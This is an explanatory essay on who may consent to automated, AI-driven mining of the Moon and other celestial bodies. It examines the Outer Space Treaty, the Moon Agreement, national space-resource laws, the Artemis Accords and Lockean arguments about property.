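# Who can consent to AI-driven mining of the Moon and other celestial bodies?

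## The treaty that makes celestial bodies shared, and what consent would mean

Suppose a mining company with a licence from one government lands robots near the Moon's south pole, where water ice has survived on some crater floors that sunlight never reaches. The robots dig up, clean and store the ice, and the company sells the water to a second firm, which splits it into hydrogen and oxygen for rocket fuel. No one lives near the crater or owns it. Who, if anyone, had to consent besides the government that granted the licence?

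The law has not settled who can consent to AI-driven mining of celestial bodies. The Space Review's *The (not quite) definitive guide to the legal construct of "space resources"* lists the United States, Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan as states whose laws give companies a right to the space resources they extract, and Japan has also authorised a mission. Space resources are materials a miner could take from a celestial body, such as water ice, metals, helium-3 (a light form of helium that is rare on Earth) and regolith (loose surface soil). In the space treaties, a celestial body is the Moon, a planet, an asteroid or another natural object in space. The rules for all celestial bodies start from the Outer Space Treaty of 1967.

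### Articles I and II

The treaty grew out of the arms race. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in 1957, governments worried about weapons in orbit and a scramble for territory, and the UN General Assembly addressed both through resolutions. In 1961 it commended two principles to states: all states are free to explore and use space and celestial bodies, and no nation may appropriate them. A 1963 declaration repeated both, and the treaty made them binding law. According to the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs' *Status of International Agreements relating to activities in outer space* (2020), the General Assembly adopted the text on 19 December 1966, and the treaty opened for signature in London, Moscow and Washington on 27 January 1967 and entered into force on 10 October 1967. Neither superpower knew then which of them would reach the Moon first, so the ban on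 territorial claims protected each in case the other did.

The American Branch of the International Law Association's *The 1967 Outer Space Treaty* (2024) reproduces the three paragraphs of Article I. The first requires anyone who explores or uses outer space to do so "for the benefit and in the interests of all countries", whatever their level of economic or scientific development, and adds that this exploration and use "shall be the province of all mankind". The second allows all states to explore and use space without discrimination and on a basis of equality, with "free access to all areas of celestial bodies". The third provides for freedom of scientific investigation.

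Article II of the Outer Space Treaty bars nations from appropriating outer space or any celestial body, whether by claiming sovereignty over it, "by means of use or occupation, or by any other means", according to the copy on the US Federal Aviation Administration's website. Lawyers call this the non-appropriation principle. A state may go anywhere on the Moon and use it, but may not make any of it its own. Lawyers disagree on whether this allows a state to dig up ice and sell it.

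In *For the Benefit of All Peoples*, a Vienna thesis on this one clause, Töpfer (2026) argues that "province of all mankind" describes an activity rather than ownership of the Moon. The grammatical subject of the sentence is "exploration and use", so the activity belongs to all mankind, and the Moon is only where it happens. The French text has *apanage*, a prerogative, which fits this reading. The Russian word, which Töpfer translates as possession or wealth, fits less well, so the argument rests mostly on the syntax. The later Moon Agreement of 1979 gives it further support, because its drafters used different words for the place and its contents. They declared the Moon and its natural resources the "common heritage of mankind", meaning that they belong to humanity as a whole under an international regime.

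Writers on space law also disagree about how much the benefit clause demands. Some read it as granting a right of equal access, or even preferential treatment for developing states, while others see a political principle with moral overtones that creates no practical obligation. In 1991 ten countries from Latin America, Africa and Asia proposed principles that would have made the clause redistributive, but the declaration that the General Assembly adopted in 1996 left each state free to settle the terms of its own cooperation. From this record, Töpfer concludes that the clause is binding and benefits all countries, including those that never joined the treaty, but does not require anyone to hand over technology or share profits. In 2019 the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space (COPUOS) adopted voluntary guidelines that tie Article I to preserving space for future generations,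 which would extend the benefit to people not yet born.

On any of these readings, the clause governs what the use of space should achieve but does not specify who decides. A trustee who must act for a child's benefit need not ask the child first. Similarly, a state could in principle owe the benefits of lunar mining to every country without having to give any of them a vote.

The treaty also has no governing body that could take such a vote, no procedure for granting a mining licence and no court of its own. By contrast, a company that wants to mine the deep seabed must obtain a contract from the International Seabed Authority, which was set up under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. The nearest thing to a common forum for space is COPUOS, which works by consensus and licenses nobody. Its membership also differs from the treaty's: the Secure World Foundation (2025), a non-profit organisation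 that works on space policy, counted 86 states that belonged to both, 18 committee members that had not joined the treaty, and 30 treaty parties that did not sit on the committee. The treaty relies instead on each state to carry out its own duties. Article IX requires a state to have due regard to other states' interests and to consult them before an activity that might cause harmful interference. Article VI requires it to authorise and supervise what its companies do in space, so the ice company had only one office to apply to.

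### How a rule comes to bind a state

International law has no legislature, and states take on most of their obligations by accepting them, most plainly by joining a treaty. A state usually signs first, which obliges it not to defeat the treaty's purpose, and becomes fully bound when it ratifies. A state that did not sign in time can accede later, and a newly independent state can take over its predecessor's commitments. The Dutch government's treaty database, in its entry *Treaty on principles governing the activities of States*, records that Malaysia signed the Outer Space Treaty in February 1967 but did not ratify it until October 2025. China never signed but acceded in 1983. Twenty signatories, including Iran and the Philippines, have still not ratified.

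A later edition of UNOOSA's table (2025) lists 116 parties as of 1 January 2025. Latvia's accession in May 2025 and Malaysia's ratification brought the total to 118. These include all the major spacefaring powers, but about 75 of the 193 UN members are not parties.

Under the general rule in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty does not bind a state that has not joined it. UNOOSA's 2025 count listed 17 parties to the Moon Agreement, and the United States, Russia and China were not among them. Those three states have no obligations under the agreement, so its "common heritage" language cannot by itself put their companies under an international regime.

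A rule of customary law can bind states that never signed a treaty. Such a rule arises when states generally follow a practice and do so because they believe the law requires it. It may not bind a state that objected openly and consistently while the rule was forming. Töpfer notes that lawyers widely regard the Outer Space Treaty as custom. If they are right, states outside the treaty may not appropriate the Moon either, and a party that withdrew, as the treaty allows on a year's notice, would still be bound by the ban on appropriation.

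When Colombia ratified the treaty in March 2024, it declared that a segment of the geostationary orbit, the high ring in which a satellite keeps pace with the turning Earth, was part of Colombia. The Dutch government's treaty database lists ten objections, from Germany, France, Canada, the Netherlands, Sweden, the United Kingdom, the United States, Russia, Japan and Mexico. Nine of the ten named Article II, and several called the declaration incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. The United States and Russia, which agree on little in space policy, objected within five weeks of each other. The objections are some evidence of how firmly states hold to Article II, but they are weak evidence about mining, because the ten governments were rejecting an open claim to territory and a state that licenses mining denies that it claims any.

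### What counts as consent

A state that ratifies a treaty consents to a rule, but consent to a particular mine needs a narrower definition. In this sense, consent is a decision that makes permissible an act that would otherwise wrong the person or group giving it. For example, a surgeon who cuts into a patient commits assault unless the patient has agreed. Consent therefore presupposes a claim that the act would otherwise violate. If nobody outside the licensing state has a claim over a lunar crater, nobody outside it can give or withhold consent to mining there. Much of the dispute over lunar mining is about whether such claims exist.

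Agreement has this effect only under certain conditions, and the ice company's licence can be held up against each of them.

A party can consent only to what it has authority over, so a tenant cannot consent to the sale of the landlord's house. The licensing government has authority over the company, and the state that registers a spacecraft keeps jurisdiction over it on the Moon, so the robots may well be under the same government's control. But Article II prevents that government from having an owner's authority over the ground they dig.

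The party also needs to know what the miners will do, how much they will take and what they may destroy. For an unsurveyed crater, some of this information may not exist when the government signs the licence.

Consent requires a real power to refuse. David Hume made this point in the eighteenth century against the idea that people consent to a government by staying in its territory. A man carried aboard a ship in his sleep, he wrote, does not accept the captain's rule merely because he fails to jump into the sea. Treaty law is less demanding. Töpfer cites the International Law Commission, the UN body that codifies international law, for the rule that a party's silence can count as accepting a practice under a treaty when the circumstances call for a reaction. A government with no space programme and a small foreign ministry might therefore legally accept lunar mining by saying nothing, even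 if its refusal would have changed nothing. Few people would consider that consent in the sense that a patient consents to treatment.

Consent covers only what was agreed to, so permission to take a thousand tonnes from one crater over ten years does not extend to another crater or an eleventh year.

Finally, the party must be able to withdraw consent while the act is going on, and the other side must then stop.

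Irreversible change, meaning change that nobody could undo on any timescale relevant to those affected, removes this last condition. Withdrawal can halt robots that are still at work, but it cannot bring back ice already used in a rocket engine, and the crater will not refill within any period that matters to people now alive or to their descendants. The Space Review contrasts this with fishing. Natural processes replace the fish that one boat catches, so others can fish later, but minerals in space, including water, are finite, and what one operator uses nobody else can use. A state that turned against the mine after ten years could save what was left, but it could no longer decide whether to mine the part already dug.

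People can consent to irreversible things, such as donating a kidney. But because the whole decision must be made beforehand, authority, information and the freedom to refuse must meet a higher standard than they would for something that could be stopped halfway. A kidney donor also bears the consequences personally, whereas most of the people who will live with an emptied crater do not exist yet. If Article I covers future generations, as the 2019 guidelines suggest, they are beneficiaries whom nobody can ask.

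### Power, standing and moral claims

Disputes about lunar mining often confuse three questions: who has the legal power to authorise it, who has legal standing to complain about it, and whose agreement it would be wrong to proceed without, regardless of the law. The answers can differ, as they can for a dam on a river. A ministry issues the permit. Farmers downstream can neither issue nor veto it, but they may be able to sue if their water stops. A village with no title to the valley floor may have neither power nor standing, but many people would still think it wrong to flood the village without its agreement.

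On the Moon, the power to authorise is the easiest of the three to identify. The company's own state must license it, and no other body can. Whether that state's power is enough remains open, because it can license only what international law allows the state itself to do.

A country's standing to complain about a mine depends on whom the licensing state owes its duties to. If the duty to use space for the benefit of all countries is owed to every country, each of them might have grounds to protest, even one that has lost nothing in particular. Töpfer draws an analogy with genocide law. The International Court of Justice has held that the duties in the Genocide Convention are owed *erga omnes*, to everyone, and linked this to the mention of mankind in the convention's preamble. The Outer Space Treaty also refers to mankind, in its preamble and in Article I. The parallel is suggestive, but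 no court has applied it to space, and it would not guarantee a hearing. In the 2006 case between the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Rwanda, which Töpfer quotes, the court affirmed that the duties were owed to all but still declined to hear the dispute because Rwanda had not accepted its jurisdiction. The right to complain about a mine also does not give a country the right to permit or forbid it.

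A party has moral standing to consent when its claim is so strong that the act is wrong without its agreement. This standing need not match legal power. A people without a state, to whom the Moon is sacred, may be in the position of the village above the dam. A government could also have a legal veto under some future treaty without having a claim that would make it wrong to proceed over its objection.

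Automated extraction, as in the opening case, is mining in which AI systems and robots do most of the prospecting, digging, processing and planning. A company that needs no crew could work faster and at more sites, which would bring irreversible change sooner. If the machines also choose where to dig next, the government that signed the licence may not know in advance what it has agreed to, which makes it harder to establish how informed its consent was and what that consent covered.

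Those who have argued over who may say yes to the ice mine give five main answers:

- The state that licenses the company may decide, alone or with partners that accept the same principles, because the treaty leaves the use of space free and gives no other state a veto.
- All states must decide together, through a common agreement or institution, because the use of space is the province of all mankind.
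- Peoples and publics must have a say as well as states, because governments do not speak for everyone who has a claim.
- For certain places nobody's consent is enough, and miners should stay out of them altogether.
- Nobody can yet give valid consent to mining on a large scale, so states should postpone that decision until they know more and have institutions fit to make it.

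## The view that the licensing state and its partners may decide

The simplest of these answers is that only the government that licensed the ice company had to agree. The United States has done the most to write this view into law. The view's defenders base it on the Outer Space Treaty, not on any claim to the Moon. They argue that a state that had to ask the others first would not have the freedom of use that Article I gives it. Article VI then makes "the appropriate State Party to the Treaty" responsible for authorising a company and names no second authority. This wording was a Cold War compromise. The Soviet Union wanted only governments to operate in space, the United States wanted to allow companies, and they agreed that companies could operate there if a state took responsibility for them.

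On this view, the licensing state's duties protect other countries, but those countries have no veto. The state must show them due regard, consult them, and pay if its company's fault damages their equipment on the Moon. Similarly, a driver owes care to everyone on the road without needing their permission to drive.

Defenders add that requiring every state's agreement would let any one government stop every mine. States could have built a common regime through the Moon Agreement, but most declined. On this reading, governments chose not to have a world licensing office, and companies need not wait for one.

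Defenders of this view assume that mining ice uses the Moon without appropriating part of it, which lawyers still dispute. Even if they are right, a lot depends on what a licensing state asks before it grants a license.

### What Congress granted in 2015

In November 2015 Congress passed the Commercial Space Launch Competitiveness Act. Its mining provisions are in the United States Code under *Space Resource Commercial Exploration and Utilization* (2023). Section 51303 lets a US citizen who recovers a space resource commercially "possess, own, transport, use, and sell" it. "Citizen" includes companies organised under American law and foreign companies that Americans control. A space resource is an "abiotic resource in situ in outer space", which covers water and minerals but not anything alive.

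The right covers only material that the miner has obtained. The ice company would own the ice in its tanks but not the ice still in the ground or the crater itself. Congress did not define "obtained", so the act does not settle whether the company owns ice once a robot heats it loose or only once the robot collects it. An article in The Space Review argued that the act leaves ownership of certain resources unclear and suggested how Congress could fix this.

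Congress also made the right subject to "the international obligations of the United States". American courts generally apply a later statute over an earlier treaty when the two conflict, so without this clause a court might have upheld a miner's title even if Article II forbade the mining. The clause limits the title to what the treaty allows. Congress assumed that the treaty permits extraction, and a company that relies on the act bears the risk that this assumption is wrong.

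The disclaimer of sovereignty is in a separate provision, section 403, which records the "sense of Congress" that the United States does not, by passing the act, assert sovereignty, exclusive rights or ownership over any celestial body. *Space Diplomacy Toward a Legal Regime for Space Resource Activities* (Riordan, Machoň and Kozák Csajková, 2026) describes the act as ruling out such claims. That is slightly too strong, since a "sense of Congress" provision expresses an opinion and binds nobody. Still, the disclaimer shows how narrow the grant is. The United States promises that its own courts will recognise who owns a tank of lunar water, but a court in Beijing or Moscow could ignore that title.

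### The executive orders and the new certificate

In April 2020 President Trump signed Executive Order 13914, which declared that the United States does not view outer space "as a global commons". A global commons is an area outside every state's jurisdiction that all may use, such as the high seas. People often infer from the label that the users should manage the area together, and the order was meant to block that inference. Trump also instructed the Secretary of State to object whenever another state or an international organisation treated the Moon Agreement as customary law. Consistent objections could keep a new customary rule from binding the United States. The order governs only American officials and cannot change other countries' rights. It also creates no rights that a person could enforce in court.

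The order did not settle which American agency would license a mine. SpacePolicyOnline's *Department of Commerce Takes Step Towards Mission Authorization* (2026) describes the delay. The 2015 act required the Obama administration to propose an arrangement, and the administration chose the Department of Transportation. Republicans in Congress preferred the Department of Commerce. A bill to give Commerce the role narrowly failed in 2018, and another attempt stalled in 2023. In August 2025 Trump ordered the Department of Commerce to design a process without waiting for Congress.

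The Office of Space Commerce acknowledged in its *Department of Commerce Proposal Responding to Executive Order 14335 Section 5* (2026) that lunar operations fall outside existing legislative authorities. So more than ten years after Congress granted the right to own space resources, no American agency had a clear mandate to license mining them. The office proposed a voluntary "Space Commerce Certification" for such activities and gave helium and rare-earth mining on the Moon as an example.

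Under the proposal, a company would describe what it plans to do, where, and when it will stop. The Secretary of Commerce would send the application to other departments and decide within 120 days, or 180 if they disagreed. Approval would be presumed. The Secretary could refuse only if the company was unlikely to keep its commitments, or the mission was likely to harm national security, breach international obligations, damage foreign relations or endanger safety, and then only if no condition on the certificate could solve the problem. A department that objected would have to show that the risk was "specific and compelling" and that no less restrictive measure would deal with it.

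None of these grounds covers harm to the celestial body itself. Officials could object to a company's plan to remove all the ice from a crater if it would breach a treaty or upset an important ally, but not because the ice would be gone. NASA could ask for conditions to protect the safety of government missions, but the proposal gives it no separate say on behalf of science. Foreign governments have no role in the procedure, so their concerns would count only if the State Department raised them. After approval, supervision could consist of periodic declarations by the company and limited reporting, unless something prompted a closer look.

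The scheme is still at an early stage. According to the Office of Space Commerce's *Space Commerce Certification*, the office chose four industry participants for a pilot in November 2026 and published a draft application form for comment. SpacePolicyOnline doubted that the certificate would be a complete solution, because the agencies that license launches and radio frequencies would still decide whether to waive their own rules. A company could also use the older procedures instead of applying.

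Another order, *Ensuring American Space Superiority* (White House, 2025), set targets of landing Americans on the Moon by 2028 and starting a permanent outpost there by 2030. It mentions "lunar economic development" but adds nothing on who may own resources, so the 2015 act remains the basis of an American miner's title.

### Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan

Three other governments have passed laws on space resources, and the four laws differ in whom they let in and what they ask.

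| Law | Who may apply | What the operator owns | What an applicant must show about harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (2015, with the 2026 proposal) | American citizens and companies | Resources once obtained | No unresolved problem of security, treaty obligations, foreign relations or safety |
| Luxembourg (2017) | Companies with their registered office and central administration in Luxembourg | Resources are "capable of being owned" | An assessment of the mission's risks, and money or insurance to cover them |
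| United Arab Emirates (2019) | People and companies under Emirati jurisdiction | Permits may cover acquiring, selling and storing resources | Conditions that the cabinet sets |
| Japan (2021) | Anyone who needs a Japanese licence to control a spacecraft | Resources mined under an approved plan, once the operator takes possession | Compliance with treaties, public safety, and prevention of harmful contamination and interference |

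Article 1 of Luxembourg's space resources law consists of one sentence, translated in the Luxembourg Space Agency's *Law of July 20th 2017* (2017) as "Space resources are capable of being owned." The French original uses the word *appropriation*, which is also the word for what Article II of the treaty forbids nations to do. According to Chambers' *Luxembourg law on the exploration and use of space resources*, legislators reasoned partly by analogy with the high seas, whose resources people can use without appropriating the sea itself. The Space Review's *Luxembourg’s law on space resources rests on a contentious relationship* reports that the government had to amend the first draft after a negative opinion from the Council of State, which advises on legislation.

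A company must obtain written authorisation from Luxembourg's ministers for the economy and space, and must follow the authorisation's terms and the country's international obligations. JD Supra's *Luxembourg sets out to become a global hub* notes that the procedures draw largely on those for the financial sector. That explains their emphasis on shareholders, managers' reputations and the ability to pay. These requirements suit banks and protect anyone the operator might have to compensate, but they are less suited to protecting a crater, which has no owner to claim damages.

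The Emirati law of 2019, which a decree-law replaced in 2023, left most of the detail to the cabinet. Japan built its resource law on a 2016 act that requires anyone who controls a spacecraft from a facility in Japan, including a foreign company, to hold a licence. Applicants must also prevent harmful contamination of space, including the Moon, and harmful interference with other countries' activities. Of the four systems, Japan's comes closest to addressing harm to the celestial body itself, though contamination is a narrower idea than depletion. The government also publishes an outline of each approved mining plan unless this would unfairly harm the operator, which gives other states some warning. In 2022 it approved a mission by the Tokyo company ispace, which had agreed to sell a little lunar soil to NASA, but the lander crashed in April 2023.

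A company can choose where to incorporate and where to put its control room, so if one state's licence is enough, it can avoid a government's conditions by moving to another country. The most lenient government's rules may then become the effective standard for everyone. Defenders reply that the licensing state remains answerable for what its companies do, which gives it a reason to be careful. That reason is much weaker when the only loss is ice that nobody else has yet tried to reach than when a mistake would damage another country's lander.

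### The Artemis Accords

The partners in this view are mainly the states that have signed the Artemis Accords. NASA and the US State Department drew up these principles in 2020, six months after Executive Order 13914 required American diplomats to seek international support for using space resources. The first signatories were Australia, Canada, Italy, Japan, Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States.

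In Section 10 of the Artemis Accords, the signatories affirm that extraction "does not inherently constitute national appropriation" of the kind that Article II forbids. The word "inherently" allows that some extraction could amount to appropriation, perhaps if an operator takes a whole deposit or stays so long that nobody else can use the site. The section does not define when this would happen. Signatories also commit to keeping their extraction within the treaty and to informing the UN Secretary-General, the public and scientists about it.

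Section 11 introduces safety zones, which are areas around an operation where normal work or an accident could reasonably cause harmful interference, for example if a landing rocket blasts dust at somebody else's instruments. The responsible state gives notice of the zone and the work inside it, and others are expected to coordinate with that state before entering. The zone's size should suit the operation and be based on accepted scientific and engineering principles, and the zone should end when the operation does. The signatories also commit to respecting free access to all areas of celestial bodies.

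Defenders see safety zones as a way to carry out the treaty's duty to consult. Without them, two operators might learn of each other only when one damaged the other's equipment. The Accords also give a zone's owner no right to keep anyone out, so a zone is not a border.

Around a mine, though, a safety zone can work much like a border. A zone with a radius of two kilometres covers more than twelve square kilometres, enough to include the whole floor of many small polar craters. Robots can also work a site for decades, long after a human crew would have gone home. If the zone lasts until the robots finish, and they finish when the ice runs out, other countries will regain undisturbed access only after the ice is gone. No signatory has yet run a safety zone around a mine, so it is not known whether rivals would insist on entering one.

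Space Daily's *The treaty that governs the Moon was written in 1967* (2026) describes the Artemis Accords as a political commitment that is not legally binding and does not amend the treaty. It put the number of signatories at 70 after Mauritius joined in July 2026. *NASA Celebrates as Artemis Accords Surpasses 75 Signatories* (Dooren, 2026) reported 76 in late September, after Albania, Croatia, Côte d'Ivoire and San Marino joined. *NASA Welcomes Uzbekistan as Newest Artemis Accords Signatory* (Shaw, 2026) reported that Uzbekistan became the 77th on 19 October.

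This is about two-fifths of the UN's members, which gives the view more support than four national laws could. But the signatories have accepted a general principle, and the Accords give them no vote on a particular mine. If the United States licensed the ice company and Uzbekistan thought the project reckless, Uzbekistan could ask for information and consultation but could not stop it. Some governments may also have signed mainly to take part in NASA's missions, so a signature is only modest evidence of a government's views on mining.

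### The Chinese-Russian lunar station

China and Russia are the most important states outside the Accords. In March 2021 they agreed to build an International Lunar Research Station, with a first version near the Moon's south pole by about 2035. The area attracts them, as it does NASA, because it has ice and high ground that stays in sunlight for much of the year.

Partners can join whole missions or contribute single instruments, and China set aside 200 kilograms on its planned Chang'e-8 lander for foreign equipment. It also offers partners scientific data and training. Countries that have signed up include Pakistan, Venezuela, Belarus, South Africa and Egypt, and Chinese officials counted 17 countries and international organisations in April 2025. Thailand and Senegal have joined both the station project and the Accords.

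The station's planners list the use of lunar resources among its purposes, but China and Russia have not published an equivalent of Section 10 explaining who would own what the station extracts. China has proposed a standing organisation for the project, which might eventually give members some influence over its rules. For now, partners share in the work and the science, and the two founders keep the leading role. A country that belongs to neither project has no more say over a Chinese-Russian mine than over an American one.

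### Property through labour

Even if the law lets a state act alone, doing so could still be wrong. Defenders who address this point often cite John Locke, whose *Two Treatises of Government* (1689) explained how private property could arise in a world God had given to everyone in common. His problem was much like the one on the Moon. If the Earth belongs to everyone, picking up an acorn seems to require everyone's agreement. Locke rejected that requirement, writing that "if such a consent as that was necessary, man had starved."

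Locke argued that people own their bodies and therefore their labour, so someone who gathers acorns comes to own them by mixing that labour with them. For Locke, water running in a fountain belongs to everyone until someone draws it into a pitcher, when it becomes theirs. Ore that a man digs where he shares a right to it with others likewise becomes his "without the assignation or consent of any body". Lunar ice in a tank seems very similar to water in a pitcher, so on this argument it would belong to whoever collected it.

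Locke also counted the turf a man's servant had cut and the grass his horse had eaten as the man's own. By the same reasoning, a company could arguably own what its robots dig up. But the argument loses some of its moral force when nobody does the work by hand, because it rests on a person's claim to their own effort and a mining company contributes mostly capital. The company could answer that engineers laboured for years to design the machines, though that labour would give it the same title whether the robots took one tonne or a million.

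Locke also argued that a farmer who tills a field comes to own it. This claim is harder to apply to the Moon, partly because of Article II and partly because it is unclear how much the worker would own. The American philosopher Robert Nozick asked in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) whether an astronaut who clears a place on Mars would own the plot, the planet or the whole uninhabited universe. The licensing states avoid this difficulty by claiming only what a miner removes, such as ice in a tank, which has a definite boundary.

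Some recent writers go further. Rand Simberg, in a 2012 paper for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, urged the United States to recognise land claims by private settlers in space. The economists Alexander Salter and Peter Leeson argued in 2014 that space businesses could sustain property rights without a government to enforce them, much as merchants have done in international trade. The philosopher Rebecca Lowe, writing in 2022 for the Adam Smith Institute in London, started from Locke but proposed conditional, temporary rights to lunar plots, for which the holders would pay rent. Rent makes sense only if other people have a claim on the land, so she concedes something to critics.

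### Whether enough is left for others

Locke attached a condition to his argument, saying that labour gives a title "at least where there is enough, and as good, left in common for others". He gave the example of a man drinking from a river, who does no harm to the next person because the whole river is still there. Where the condition holds, nobody loses anything, so nobody's consent is needed.

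A small mine on a body the size of the Moon easily meets this condition for ordinary regolith, but usable ice is much scarcer. Suppose, with invented figures, that a crater holds a million tonnes of recoverable ice and the company's robots extract a thousand tonnes in the first year. At a constant rate, the company would take only 2.5 per cent of the ice in 25 years. If it instead added robots and raised its output by a quarter each year, it would pass the halfway point during the 22nd year and run out of ice during the 25th. A country that started a space programme in year 20, when most of the ice was still there, might arrive to find none.

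If "as good" means ice of similar quality in a similarly accessible place, the company in the second case breaks Locke's condition. It is hard to say exactly when, because no single load did harm, yet together they left nothing. Locke's test works best for individual acts of taking, but an automated mine can repeat and expand the same act for decades under one licence.

Nozick offered a looser version of the condition, under which a person may take something if others end up no worse off than they would have been had it stayed in common use. A country with no rockets could not have reached the ice anyway, and it might gain if the company sold water on the Moon for less than the cost of bringing it from Earth. On this reading, one operator could take most of the deposit without wronging anyone, provided it sold to any buyer at a reasonable price. But Nozick held that someone who owns the only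 water hole in a desert may not charge whatever they like, even if they came to own it fairly and the other holes dried up later.

The two versions differ on which comparison matters. Nozick compares a world in which the company mines the ice with one in which the ice stays open to all. A critic would also compare it with a world in which several countries share the ice under agreed limits, where the late-arriving country does much better. Locke's argument does not show that Nozick's comparison is the right one, and choosing it favours whoever arrives first.

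Locke's argument therefore gives good support to early, small-scale mining without general consent. That support weakens as one operator takes a larger share of a scarce deposit, and then depends on prices and access that somebody would have to regulate. The American proposal and the laws of Luxembourg and Japan do not require applicants to show how much they will leave for others, so a licence under them is no evidence that the operator meets Locke's condition.

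### Licensing what nobody owns

An old legal maxim holds that nobody can give what they do not have. The United States says it owns no part of the Moon, and Article II would forbid it to. Critics ask how it can then make a company the owner of lunar ice. A landlord can let a tenant cut timber because the landlord owns the trees, but the licensing state does not own the ice.

Defenders answer with the example of fishing, which Luxembourg's legislators used. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, no state may claim sovereignty over the high seas, yet countries routinely license their vessels to fish there, and the fish belong to whoever catches them. The licence lifts the state's own restriction on its vessel and sets conditions, but the crew's title comes from the catch rather than from the state. A mining licence could work the same way, with the government permitting its company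 to dig and the company gaining ownership by digging.

This answers the maxim by showing that a state can license an activity in a place it does not own. The argument still depends on a rule that lets anyone take the resource. At sea, that rule is the freedom to fish, which states accept and the Convention sets out expressly. The Outer Space Treaty provides for a freedom of "use" but does not mention taking resources.

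In the fishing example, states also adopted limits together. In the 1980s, fleets from Japan, South Korea, Poland and China fished for pollock in a patch of the central Bering Sea outside American and Russian waters. Their catch exceeded 1.4 million tonnes in 1989 and fell to roughly 10,000 tonnes by 1992. The governments suspended fishing there from 1993, and the fishery has not reopened. Under a 1995 UN agreement on fish stocks, states that fish a shared stock are expected to join the regional body that manages it or apply its limits, so a licence from the vessel's own government is no longer enough.

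## The view that all states must decide together

The fleets in the Bering Sea stopped fishing because their governments agreed to stop. People who want all states to decide about lunar mining together want a similar agreement before the ice is gone, and they want governments without spacecraft to help write it. They rely on the same Article I of the Outer Space Treaty as the licensing states but give more weight to "province of all mankind" than to the freedom of use. They argue that if using the Moon is the business of all mankind, the government that licensed the ice company could consent only on its own behalf.

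Governments have tried to put this idea into practice in two ways. The Moon Agreement of 1979 is a binding treaty whose few parties promised to create an international regime for mining. Since 2021, a working group of the COPUOS Legal Subcommittee has been drafting non-binding principles that would leave licensing to each state but set out what all states expect of miners.

### Common heritage

In November 1967, a few weeks after the Outer Space Treaty entered into force, Malta's ambassador Arvid Pardo brought the phrase "common heritage of mankind" into UN politics with a speech to the General Assembly about the ocean floor. He feared that only rich countries would be able to reach the seabed's minerals and would divide them up. According to *Resource extraction in outer space*, the speech led to the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Also in 1967, the Argentine lawyer Aldo Armando Cocca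 made a similar case about the Moon in COPUOS, and in 1970 Argentina proposed a treaty on lunar resources.

Lawyers usually find five elements in the idea of common heritage: nobody may appropriate the area, states manage it jointly, they share the benefits, they use it only for peaceful purposes, and they preserve it for later generations. Joint management separates common heritage from the freedom to fish on the high seas. In a common heritage area, the resources already belong to everyone, so a company that wants them needs a collective decision.

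### What the Moon Agreement requires

The agreement covers the Moon and the other celestial bodies of the solar system, apart from the Earth. Article 11 contains its rules on resources. In the first paragraph, the parties declare the Moon and its natural resources the common heritage of mankind and add that this idea "finds its expression" in the agreement, above all in the paragraph on a future regime. The drafters thus tied the meaning of "common heritage" to a regime that did not exist yet.

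The second paragraph of Article 11 of the Moon Agreement repeats the Outer Space Treaty's ban on national appropriation, and the third goes further. Article II of the Outer Space Treaty mentions only national appropriation, and some people have argued that this leaves room for private ownership. Under the Moon Agreement, no state, organisation, company or person can own the surface, the ground below it or "natural resources in place". Putting a station or a robot on the Moon does not create ownership of the ground beneath it.

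The words "in place" in the Moon Agreement cover ice in the crater floor but not ice in a tank. The American delegate told COPUOS in 1979 that the drafters had chosen the words so that a miner could own resources after removing them. On that reading, the Moon Agreement and the American law of 2015 both allow the ice company to own the ice in its tanks, but they differ over who may let it start digging.

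In the fifth paragraph, the parties undertake to establish an international regime to govern exploitation "as such exploitation is about to become feasible". The negotiators did not define "feasible". A demonstration lander that scoops up a few kilograms of soil shows that the digging works, but not that anyone could mine at a profit. The duty also does not start automatically. The UN Secretary-General convenes a review conference if a third of the parties ask for one and a majority agrees. With 17 parties, six must ask and nine must agree. The General Assembly considered a review in 1994, ten years after the agreement entered into force, and decided to do nothing.

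The Moon Agreement does not ban mining before the regime exists, although critics concluded that it does. The American delegate said in 1979 that it contains no such ban. In 2008 several parties, including Austria, the Netherlands and Mexico, told the Legal Subcommittee that private companies could mine commercially as long as they respected the common heritage principle. But a party that licensed the ice company today would have to keep the work compatible with the purposes of the future regime, and investors would not know what those purposes would later cost them.

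Article 11 lists four main purposes: orderly and safe development of the resources, rational management, wider opportunities to use them, and "an equitable sharing by all States Parties" in the benefits. The shares need not be equal, because the parties must give special consideration to the needs of developing countries and to the efforts of countries that helped to explore the Moon. A country that had never launched a satellite and a country whose probe had found the ice would therefore both have a claim to favourable treatment, and the negotiators left no formula for weighing one claim against the other. States outside the agreement would have no share, although the agreement describes the resources as the common heritage of mankind.

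The negotiators did not settle how the regime would make decisions either. It might vote on a licence for each mine, or set general rules and leave licensing to governments. A state that ratifies the agreement therefore consents to negotiate without knowing the result. This only weakly meets the condition that consent be informed, though the state could still refuse the regime once it saw the terms.

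Two other articles apply even before a regime exists. Under Article 7, parties must prevent "the disruption of the existing balance" of the Moon's environment, whether by contamination or in other ways. Stripping the ice from an entire crater would be hard to reconcile with this duty, even if the mining contaminated nothing. Article 6 lets scientific missions take samples and use lunar materials in quantities suited to their work. Scientists could melt ice for drinking water at a research station, but the article does not cover selling water to make rocket fuel.

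### Why the space powers stayed out

The General Assembly adopted the Moon Agreement without a vote in December 1979, and it entered into force in July 1984 after five states had ratified it. The United States and the Soviet Union never signed it.

In the United States, opposition came mainly from people who hoped to use lunar resources. The L5 Society, a group that wanted to build settlements in space, hired a lobbyist and campaigned against the agreement in 1979 and 1980. Its members feared that companies would not invest without knowing what rules they would face. They saw an example of what those rules might be in the law of the sea negotiations, where developing countries were pressing for an international authority that would both license seabed mining and do its own. Leading senators told the State Department that they had doubts, and the Carter administration stopped pursuing the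 agreement. President Trump's 2020 order made objection to it formal policy.

Soviet delegates objected to the phrase "common heritage" throughout the drafting, arguing that heritage implies inheritance and inheritance implies an owner. They accepted it in the final compromise, but their government did not join the Moon Agreement. China was not yet a member of COPUOS when negotiations ended and has not joined the agreement since. France and India signed it but have not ratified it.

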